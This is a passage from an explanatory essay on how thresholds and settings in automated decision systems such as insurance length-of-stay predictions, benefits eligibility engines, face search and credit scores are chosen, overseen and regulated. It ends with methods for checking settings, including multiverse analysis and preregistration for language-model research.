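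So it matters a great deal whether the company applied the target to individual managers. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. Three former case managers, however, said that supervisors focused on their length-of-stay numbers and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. The documents support her on one point, since the target appeared in a list of one case manager's goals for 2023.

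UnitedHealth denies using the tool, or encouraging staff to use it, to refuse care. It says medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". A 1 percent tolerance is hard to explain if the company regards them only as estimates.

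There is a case for limiting overrides. Nursing homes used to earn large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and the evidence from Dawes onwards suggests that a formula may well predict an average stay better than a therapist does. Many of the extensions case managers wanted could have been poor overrides. But the managers met patients in person and followed them for weeks, so they often knew things that nobody could have known when the algorithm made its prediction. NaviHealth has published no study of the algorithm's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how often the managers were right.

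Dolores Millam's case suggests what a prediction can miss. After she broke her leg in 2020, her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a few days after that period ended, while staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

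### What the appeals show

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed these denials, but that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were overturned.

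The first figure describes only the denials that patients challenged, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains, but posts on social media have presented it as the algorithm's error rate. If the complaint is right, two in every 1,000 patients denied coverage appeal, and nearly all of them win. The other 998 denials might be mostly wrong or mostly right. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but so are people with determined relatives like Millam's daughter. An auditor would need a random sample of the unchallenged denials to find out how many were wrong.

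### Where the lawsuit stands

When the families sued, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case "has no merit". Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims in February 2025 because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

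Another judge in the case ruled on which evidence UnitedHealth had to produce in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth had objected that some of the families' requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge left that dispute for later and ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. She did not require the source code, rules or underlying data, but she did require records, going back to November 2017, of how the company evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations. For this question, those records may well be more useful than the code, which could not show how free staff were to depart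 from a prediction.

The order also mentions a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company could have changed other policies in the same period. The judge allowed the families to see documents from before 2019 so that they can compare the two periods.

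The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the families until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed since. In August the families filed a *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), objecting to UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. HEALTH CARE un-covered has since reported a new answer from the company and further scheduling orders, but no ruling on whether physicians or the algorithm decided when payment stopped.

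## Who should answer for a setting, and what the law requires

The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict have a case because the company's plan documents promised that staff would decide their claims. Most people turned down by a program have no such promise and must rely on general law. Much of that law treats making a rule and applying it as separate acts. A legislature or agency makes the rule in public, and an official then applies it to one person, who can appeal. Someone who changes a parameter makes and applies a rule at once, and can alter the outcome for thousands of people without any public procedure.

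### Income limits that no law contained

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and they must give a person notice and a hearing before taking away a benefit. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that software undermines both protections. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, and hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

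Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to work out who qualifies for food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. A contractor built the engine that processes the rules, and state programmers entered the rules in its tables. By April 2007 they had entered more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. The Denver Post reported the problem in May 2005, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007.

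An income limit is a parameter, and in this case somebody had set one where the law had none, probably by accident. Citron's later article with Ryan Calo, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), says that wrong rules got into benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention than by intent. But losing insurance harms a patient just as much when the cause is a typing error as when it is a policy.

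Colorado did have human oversight. The system only recommended decisions, and eligibility workers reviewed the recommendations and made the final decisions. While they waited for programmers to correct the rules, the workers entered fictitious data to get around the errors. This may have helped the applicants whose cases they were handling, but it left the faulty rules in place for later applicants and put false information in the records. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. Citron thinks the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic.

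Appeals are a poor way to find a faulty rule. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find the rule, and the claimant stands to gain $5,000. A court that considers only her case will refuse the investigation. But if the same rule has cost 500 other people $5,000 each, the investigation is worth $2.5 million to them. Citron wants courts to count that benefit.

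She also proposes that vendors publish their source code, that independent policy experts write test cases with known answers, and that public boards comment on a system's design. Agencies would run the tests before launch and whenever a policy changed. She would not require a public consultation to correct a plain mistake, but she thinks some interpretations go far enough to count as new rules, as when the Colorado system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

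These proposals would have suited Colorado well. The statute determines the right answer for a test case about a cancer patient, so testing would have revealed an illegal income limit at once. The proposals are less helpful for a threshold on a fraud score, because no statute sets how many innocent claimants an agency may flag for each fraud it catches. Published code may not contain the threshold either, since programs often read such values from a separate file. The public board is the most useful part of her plan for a setting like that, because its members could argue about the threshold itself.

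Colorado still uses the system. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a briefing by the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an anti-poverty group, reports that the state has paid Deloitte, which maintains the programming, $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018. The Colorado General Assembly has ordered a redesign by July 2028, with replacement technology and state authority over its "strategy, roadmap, and measurement of user outcomes and experience". That should make it clearer who is in charge, but it does not establish a procedure for approving a setting such as an income limit.

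### Buying a policy with the software

In Colorado, public employees at least wrote the rules themselves. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) extends Citron's argument to machine-learning systems that agencies buy ready-made. Agencies typically have no say in these systems' confidence thresholds or in the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Federal law exempts contracts from the public comment that a new rule requires, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. An agency can therefore adopt a policy by buying a system, without the public comment that might have been required if it had written the policy as a rule.

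Agencies often know little about the algorithmic systems they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, whose child welfare hotline was discussed earlier, supplied both its algorithm and a detailed account of its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve.

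The *Loomis* case in Wisconsin had the same gap. The state said that COMPAS compares each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender, and the constitution limits the use of gender in sentencing. Yet the courts never established how COMPAS used gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had left that choice to the vendor.

Their example from the food stamp programme shows how such a choice can do harm. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery shops that served East African Muslims, because a program had found suspicious patterns in their sales. Customers made large purchases minutes apart, often for an even number of dollars. But many lacked transport and shopped in groups, some bought a whole goat to freeze, and they ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Whether to apply one definition of "unusual" to every shop in the country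 is a policy decision, even if it looks technical.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to give public reasons for choices like this, with help from a central team of government technologists modelled on two federal offices, 18F and the US Digital Service. But in 2025 the government closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. According to Ho, Martin and colleagues in *Evaluation as Due Process*, that department has sought to dismantle the civil service through mass layoffs and rapid use of AI. An agency without technical staff can demand a vendor's reasons but will struggle to judge them. Mulligan and Bamberger also propose "contestable design", meaning software that shows users the parameters that embody value judgements and lets them intervene. The difficulty is that most users leave settings alone, and some are content with a control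 that does nothing.

*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) suggests a cheaper remedy, which is to put the trade-off in the contract. A police force can require no more than two wrong results per 100 searches for any ethnic group, measured on the force's own pictures, without understanding neural networks. It needs to keep measuring, because a software update can change the error rate even if nobody changes the threshold.

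### Whether opacity is a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that vendors can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody can explain their systems. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and other people can examine the reasons for that decision without following every calculation. Kroll would therefore have the law require a record of the assumptions and choices behind a system, and of why its controllers thought it adequate. He thinks this would do more good than explaining each output. For instance, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. A borrower would learn from an explanation of one refusal only that they should dress better, but anyone reviewing the model properly would reject it, because nice clothes don't make people creditworthy.

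This argument is persuasive for thresholds, because a hospital can always record who chose 25, what other values they considered and what error rates they expected. It is less persuasive for large learned models. Kroll grants that machine-learning systems are hard to understand mechanically, and calls it malpractice to deploy one without finding out enough about it. Cofone, who agrees with most of the argument, accepts that even the engineers who built a language model often can't say why an input produced a particular output. But they can still describe the data, the tests and the error rates.

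A developer can also keep good records of a setting and still be wrong about its effect. Anthropic knew exactly why it had limited the length of Claude Code's messages, but its first tests missed the harm, and secrecy played no part in this. Kroll could fairly answer that broader tests later found the problem, so better validation was possible all along. His claim still holds, but the record he wants will be close to complete for a threshold and only partial for a prompt.

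In some systems there may be no setting to record. Ho and colleagues describe a state agency that claims its AI "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. In Colorado, an investigator could eventually find the row of the table that contained the illegal income limit. A model that learned its rules from past decisions could apply the same limit without such a row, and an investigator could detect it only by testing the model on many cases.

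### Policies that assume a capable overseer

Legislators often respond to these problems by requiring a human to check the algorithm's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green identifies two flaws. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do. The policies also look like a safeguard, which helps governments adopt bad algorithms and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to the people checking the output.

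The policies also mostly cover judging one output at a time. A benefits officer who may reject any fraud alert has all the discretion such a policy promises, but no say over the threshold for raising alerts. She may also have little time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times in 2025 that the people who oversee such systems "have many cases to review".

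Green's first claim is a little too strong if it means that oversight never works. Allegheny County's hotline staff did correct some wrong scores, because they could look at records the tool had misread. But his remedy allows for such cases. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although the evidence may be hard to get. Researchers learned how the hotline staff coped with wrong scores only because a fault had produced some. An agency that wanted to test its oversight in advance would have to plant errors in a trial.

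Approval before adoption also doesn't cover later changes. British police raised their face-match threshold in 2024 and lowered it within weeks. Requiring public approval for each change would have exposed the second one, but it would also have delayed the first, which was meant to reduce racial bias. One solution would be to let a change take effect at once but expire after, say, 60 days unless an outside body confirmed it.

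### Operators who take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title term for people who answer for a machine they barely control, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can instead end up protecting the technology's reputation, because investigators and journalists blame the nearest human.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how an operator can be blamed instead of the people who chose a setting. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the distraction of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's software waited one second before braking when it detected an emergency, because the engineers wanted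 to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator was plainly at fault, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But she hadn't chosen the one-second delay and couldn't have changed it from her seat. Elish describes the problem more than she proposes a remedy. The obvious remedy is to hold each party responsible for what it controls, so that the operator answers for her attention and the company for the delay.

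That principle is harder to apply to defaults. If a hospital could have changed a vendor's default threshold but didn't, both the hospital and the vendor had some control. It seems reasonable to hold the vendor responsible unless it told the hospital what the error rates would be at other settings. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid blame by making every setting adjustable.

### What the EU AI Act reaches

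The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were postponed and will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers human oversight. It requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the kind of ability that Green doubts people have. For remote biometric identification, such as face searches, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police. These requirements concern outputs or the system as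 a whole. Article 14 does not expressly require that anyone overseeing the system know its threshold or be able to change it.

Article 13 is more relevant to the setting because it requires the provider to give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A vendor of face-search software might comply by giving the error rates at its recommended threshold. But a police force choosing a threshold needs the error rates at several thresholds, as in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, and the Article doesn't clearly require the vendor to provide them.

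Only Annex IV covers the setting fully. It requires the provider's technical documentation to include the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its different parameters, and decisions about trade-offs. This is close to the record that Kroll asks for. The Act does not define "parameters", so a provider could take the word to mean learned weights, but a threshold is surely a design choice in any case. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Neither the hospital that bought the software nor the patient has a general right to see it.

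### "Main parameters" of a social media feed

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that recommend content to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change those parameters. Small companies are exempt.

Article 27 uses "parameters" in a different sense. It requires platforms to disclose the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. A video site, for example, would have to disclose that it considers a user's viewing history and explain why this counts for more than a video's age. It would not have to disclose how much more, or report changes to that figure. Users therefore learn what kinds of settings exist but not their values.

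If a platform offers several versions of its feed, it must let users switch between them easily. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling. These rules let users choose a setting, although the evidence on defaults suggests that few will.

### Two court rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

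The GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing can cover a credit score even when a lender makes the final decision. A German woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, how it calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain how the score was calculated, and it would not have the information to do so.

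In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

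That kind of explanation tells a person roughly where the threshold is. Suppose an agency gives an applicant a score of 640 and tells her that without one missed payment she would have scored 655 and got the loan. She then knows that the threshold is above 640 and no higher than 655. But the agency may not know the threshold, because the lender sets it. *SCHUFA* closed a gap between the company that calculates a score and the company that uses it, but a similar gap could open over the threshold if each company explains only its own part.

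### British and American rules in force

Britain rewrote its version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rule has applied since February 2026. It generally allows significant decisions to be solely automated, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

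These safeguards concern the decision about one person and do not mention the setting behind it. They also apply only when no human has meaningfully checked the decision. If an officer properly examines every face-match result, the safeguards probably do not cover the search, whatever the threshold and however many false positives it produces. The Home Office's proposed facial recognition law might fill that gap for the police.

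In the United States, a federal regulation (42 CFR 422.101) has since January 2024 required private insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans, such as UnitedHealth, to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators issued guidance limiting how insurers use an algorithm's output, which said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself be the basis for ending payment.

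The same regulation does cover some settings. An insurer may write its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them with the supporting evidence. If it refused care to anyone with a risk score below 30, it would seem to have to publish that cut-off as a coverage criterion. It probably would not have to publish a performance target that keeps staff within 1 percent of a prediction, although the target could affect just as many patients.

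American protection is patchy beyond that. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes welfare fraud algorithms as largely unaccountable to the people accused of fraud. Colorado had passed a broader law that guaranteed notice, an explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law in April 2026, and the state cut the law back within weeks, before any court had ruled.

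### Who approves a change, and who finds out

None of these rules establishes in general who must approve a new threshold, though the AI Act comes closest. Under the Act, a change that was not planned in the provider's original assessment and affects the system's compliance counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. A deployer that makes such a change can take on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that moves an alert threshold within the range its vendor planned for should therefore not need permission, while one that goes outside that range risks becoming responsible for the whole system. This discourages reckless changes, but it also gives hospitals another reason to keep the vendor's default, even when their own patients' records suggest a better value.

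People have even less chance of learning a threshold's value. Organisations that keep thresholds secret often say that publishing them would let people cheat. Cofone replies that this is a risk only if people can easily change what the system measures without genuinely improving their position. The organisations' argument is sound for a bank that flags every transfer above £1,000, because a fraudster who knew the threshold would send £999. It is weak for a police face search, because knowing that the threshold is 0.8 doesn't help a burglar make his face less like his custody photograph.

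Even the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the most generous of these rules to the individual, is about how a company used one person's data. Suppose a lender raises its cut-off from 630 to 650 on 1 March and refuses an applicant who scored 640 the next day. She can probably find out which missed payment counted against her, but the lender probably doesn't have to tell her that she would have got the loan in February.

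## Checks that expose a bad setting

A lender can check whether a new cut-off is a good one, even if its customers never learn that it changed. The procedure works for most opaque systems, and each step catches errors that the others miss. The organisation lists the settings in force, tests the system on cases with known answers, varies the settings that matter, and compares the results with those of an independent method. It also records who chose each value, and it approves and tests every change.

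### Listing the values in force

The list of settings should include those that nobody chose, such as defaults and the software version. It should also give the value each setting actually has, which may not be the one the user asked for, because a command, a configuration file and a built-in default can all set the same parameter. *Software engineering for scientific big data analysis* (Grüning, Lampa and colleagues, 2019) advises developers to log the final value when the program starts, so that users can spot an accidental override. *Ten simple rules for making research software more robust* (Taschuk and Wilson, 2017) recommends that programs print every parameter and software version alongside the results.

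A log can still mislead by listing a setting that has no effect. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) found published speech software that accepts a random seed, a number that should make its random choices repeatable, but never uses it. A log would list the default seed of 42, but two runs with that seed could divide the data differently.

A user can find a dead control like this by moving it to an extreme and checking whether the output changes. An alert threshold of 100 should silence almost every alert. A language model's wording should vary much less at a temperature of 0 than at 1, so a few minutes of testing would probably have shown that OpenRouter was ignoring the temperature setting.

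Listing the settings catches those that someone forgot, overrode or never connected. It misses bad values that someone entered correctly and any values hidden in the vendor's code.

### Cases with known answers

The next step is to run the system on cases where the right answer is known. A hospital can use last year's patients, whose diagnoses it has since confirmed, and a researcher who labels texts with a language model can use texts that people have already labeled. Grüning and colleagues suggest that developers prepare such inputs and expected outputs for several parameter settings before they write the program.

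Testing a system on cases with known answers catches errors whatever their cause, and the tester doesn't need to know how the system works. But it can miss errors that occur only in harder cases than those tested. A face search that does well on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones, so the test cases should resemble real cases, including the difficult ones.

It also misses rare errors if there are too few cases. Suppose a setting makes the system fail in a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that $n$ random test cases all pass is

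$$(1-p)^n$$

A system with a failure rate of 2 percent will pass all of 100 test cases about 13 percent of the time. If all $n$ cases pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. At that confidence level, 100 passes rule out a failure rate above about 3 percent, but ruling out one above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 passes.

### Varying the settings

Many questions have no known answer to test against. For these, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the procedure under other defensible settings to see whether the conclusion changes. The most thorough version, a multiverse analysis, covers every combination of the reasonable options.

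Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing transparency*, introduced the term and tried the method on a 2013 paper by Durante and colleagues. That paper reported that women's religious and political views shift with their fertility, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Durante's team had to choose which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, whom to count as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed other reasonable options for each choice, taking them where possible from the team's other papers.

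The first study had 180 possible combinations of choices, of which 120 were consistent. The published result for religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. Of the 210 combinations in the second study, 42 percent gave a significant result for religiosity and 46 percent for voting preference.

The analysis also showed which choices mattered. The published analysis counted women as single if they answered the relationship question with "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as in relationships made most of the religiosity results in the second study non-significant. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have removed this choice and reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

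### A robust conclusion and a fragile one

An invented example shows how to read the results. A researcher has a language model label 10,000 articles from two newspapers. She wants to know whether newspaper A reports protests more often than newspaper B, and whether protest coverage rose from one year to the next. She can vary three settings: the model (X or Y), the minimum length of an article (none, 50 words or 100 words), and whether a strike counts as a protest. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and any difference above 1.2 is statistically significant.

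| Model | Minimum length | A minus B, no strikes | A minus B, with strikes | Change over time, no strikes | Change over time, with strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | None | 3.4 | 4.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| X | 50 words | 3.6 | 4.7 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| X | 100 words | 3.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Y | None | 2.8 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Y | 50 words | 3.0 | 4.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Y | 100 words | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

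The difference between the newspapers is robust, because it is significant in all 12 combinations of settings, but the rise over time appears only in the six that count strikes. Changing the model or the minimum length moves the estimate by at most 0.7 points, while including strikes adds at least 1.6. The results for the rise are split because the newspapers reported more strikes, while their coverage of other protests hardly changed.

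*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) presents such results as a graph. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve, with a panel below that marks the options used for each estimate. For the change over time, the curve would have six points near zero and then six well above it, and the panel would show that the upper six all include strikes.

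The method also includes a joint test of all 12 combinations, because analyses of the same articles are not independent pieces of evidence. The researcher could shuffle the dates of the articles, rerun all 12 combinations, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled data rarely produce as many significant results as the real data, chance is an unlikely explanation, although the test can't show whether a strike is a protest. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings, from one paper on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and another on hurricanes with male and female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

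### Too many combinations

Ten settings with three values each give $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations, which would take 41 days to run at one minute each. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, mention even larger analyses, with billions of models.

An analyst can use fewer runs by changing one setting at a time, which takes 21 runs, and then trying every combination of the three settings with the largest effects, which takes 27. This can miss settings that matter only in combination with others. A random sample of combinations can reveal some of those. With a sample of 300, she can estimate the share of combinations that support her conclusion to within about 6 percentage points, though she will probably miss a problem that occurs in only one combination in 1,000.

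### The padding objection

An analyst can get almost any percentage from a multiverse by choosing what goes into it. In the invented example, half of the combinations show a rise over time. Suppose the researcher adds two more definitions of a protest, one that includes strikes and petitions and one that includes strikes and boycotts. If both give much the same results as strikes alone, 18 of the 24 combinations, or 75 percent, now show a rise, although she has learned almost nothing new.

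Padding can also make a sound result look fragile. Rohrer and colleagues describe a published set of analyses whose results varied widely. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed them in 2025, she first specified exactly which effect the models should estimate. Many of the models were unjustified by that standard, and these had produced much of the variation. In another dispute, two teams ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers' well-being and technology use. One concluded that any association was small, while the other found a substantial negative association between well-being and social media use among girls.

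Steegen et al. accept that choosing the options is subjective, but argue that showing only one combination is much more misleading. This argument is good if readers can see the whole table, because they can ignore the combinations they consider indefensible. Someone who doesn't regard strikes as protests can read the "no strikes" columns and see that nothing rose. The argument is much weaker if readers get only a headline such as "75 percent of analyses agree", because they may mistake the percentage for the probability that the conclusion is true.

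Gelman, who co-wrote both papers, now joins Rohrer and Hullman in urging people not to take the multiverse too seriously. They consider it most useful for criticising a result and finding weak points in theory or measurement. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes having a wider group supply the options, which makes the list harder to pad because the analyst no longer controls it alone.

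### An independent method

The combinations in a multiverse usually all run on the same program and data, so a bug in the program affects all of them. Comparing the results with those of a different program, preferably one that uses a different algorithm, can reveal the bug. The S-Plus error was discovered this way.

Programs that should give the same results often differ. Samsonau cites experiments by Les Hatton in which agreement between independent implementations of the same algorithms gradually fell from six significant figures to one. People analyzing the same data also make different choices. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset, and no two prepared the images in the same way.

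A disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong. The analyst can look for the cause by replacing the steps of one method with those of the other, one at a time, until the results match. If the two methods agree from the start, she should still check that they don't share a default setting.

### Fixing settings in advance

None of these checks stops a researcher from trying settings until she gets the result she wants. Preregistration makes this much harder because she publishes her hypothesis, settings and analysis plan before she sees the data, so readers can compare the plan with what she did. A hospital can similarly decide before a trial to adopt, for example, the lowest threshold that gives no more than eight false alerts for every true one.

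Preregistration is harder with language models, because a researcher can secretly test her prompts on a model before she registers them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that she commit to using a model that has not been released yet. She develops her procedure on current models, then registers the prompt, the temperature and other settings, the rules for handling invalid answers, and which future models will qualify. She runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

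Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, in which the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories. The researchers tried eleven configurations with different prompts, temperatures and other settings, some of which nudged the model towards the false conclusion. They counted a configuration as manipulated, or "hacked", if it labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or judged the second day lower in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

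They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false result on GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration. Only one of them, a food-diary configuration with a temperature of 2, also produced a false result on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, false results did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

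These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of a new model. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of diaries would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time, and such a lucky result would usually disappear in a second test on any model. Thomas and colleagues note that a standard significance test would require 59 percent, which only two of the diary results reached, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For the reviews, the one false result that failed to carry over to Grok 4.20 was a drop from four reviews in 100 to two.

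The case for the protocol rests mainly on the fact that nobody can tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet, and less on those numbers. A researcher must commit to a configuration in advance, because if she simply waited for a newer model, she could search again on that one, and other configurations did produce false results on Grok 4.20. Even then, she could secretly register many plans and report only the one that worked, although registries have some defences against this. The protocol adds little delay, since the median wait for the next qualifying model in the study was about 10 days. But it has been tried only on yes-or-no questions, with models from four companies.

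Preregistration also doesn't show whether a result is robust. As Steegen et al. point out, a researcher who registers one arbitrary combination of choices still reports only that one. She can avoid this by registering the whole multiverse.

### Recording and changing a setting

The record Kroll recommends can be a few lines long for each setting. Suppose a hospital records, for its alert threshold, that the sepsis committee expected eight false alerts for every true one. If the real number is 20, staff will know something is wrong. Without the record, they would have nothing to compare that number with.

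Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. An honest record of reasons will therefore contain entries such as "vendor's default" or "no particular reason", and those settings are good candidates for a sensitivity analysis. Reviewers can use the record to find settings that nobody chose, but it won't help them find a wrong value that someone chose for a plausible reason.

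Changes to settings need their own procedure. Taschuk and Wilson advise programmers to develop each change in a separate copy of the code and test it before merging it into the main version. They also recommend numbering every release and keeping old versions available. An organisation can treat a threshold the same way, by having a second person approve each change and keeping the old value so it can be restored.

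Testing a new threshold can take fairly little work, because the outcome changes only for cases that score between the old and new values. In the invented fraud example, an investigator could compare thresholds of 60 and 80 by reviewing only the 80 cases that score between them.

Approval and testing catch careless changes and harmful software updates, but they miss a setting that becomes unsuitable without anyone changing it, for example because a hospital starts to admit older patients. So the organisation should also repeat its tests on a schedule.

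### Safer software

Developers can prevent some of these errors. Taschuk and Wilson recommend that a program check at the start whether its inputs are in a reasonable range, and omit a default when no reasonable one exists. Without a default, users have to choose a value before they get a result, although some will copy one from a tutorial.

Programs should also warn users when a calculation reaches its maximum number of rounds before it converges. This warning won't appear if a slow calculation meets its stopping rule too early, as in the air pollution study, but rerunning the calculation with a stricter rule can reveal the problem. If each round removes only 1 percent of the remaining error, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the answer by about 0.09, or 90 times the original tolerance. A program could run this comparison automatically and warn the user about the difference.

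Other software looks for mistakes in the code itself. Samsonau's scicode-lint uses a small language model to check scientific code for 66 kinds of error, such as an unused random seed or data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and inflates the measured accuracy. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, depends on the code and the type of warning:

| Code checked | Who judged the warnings | Precision |
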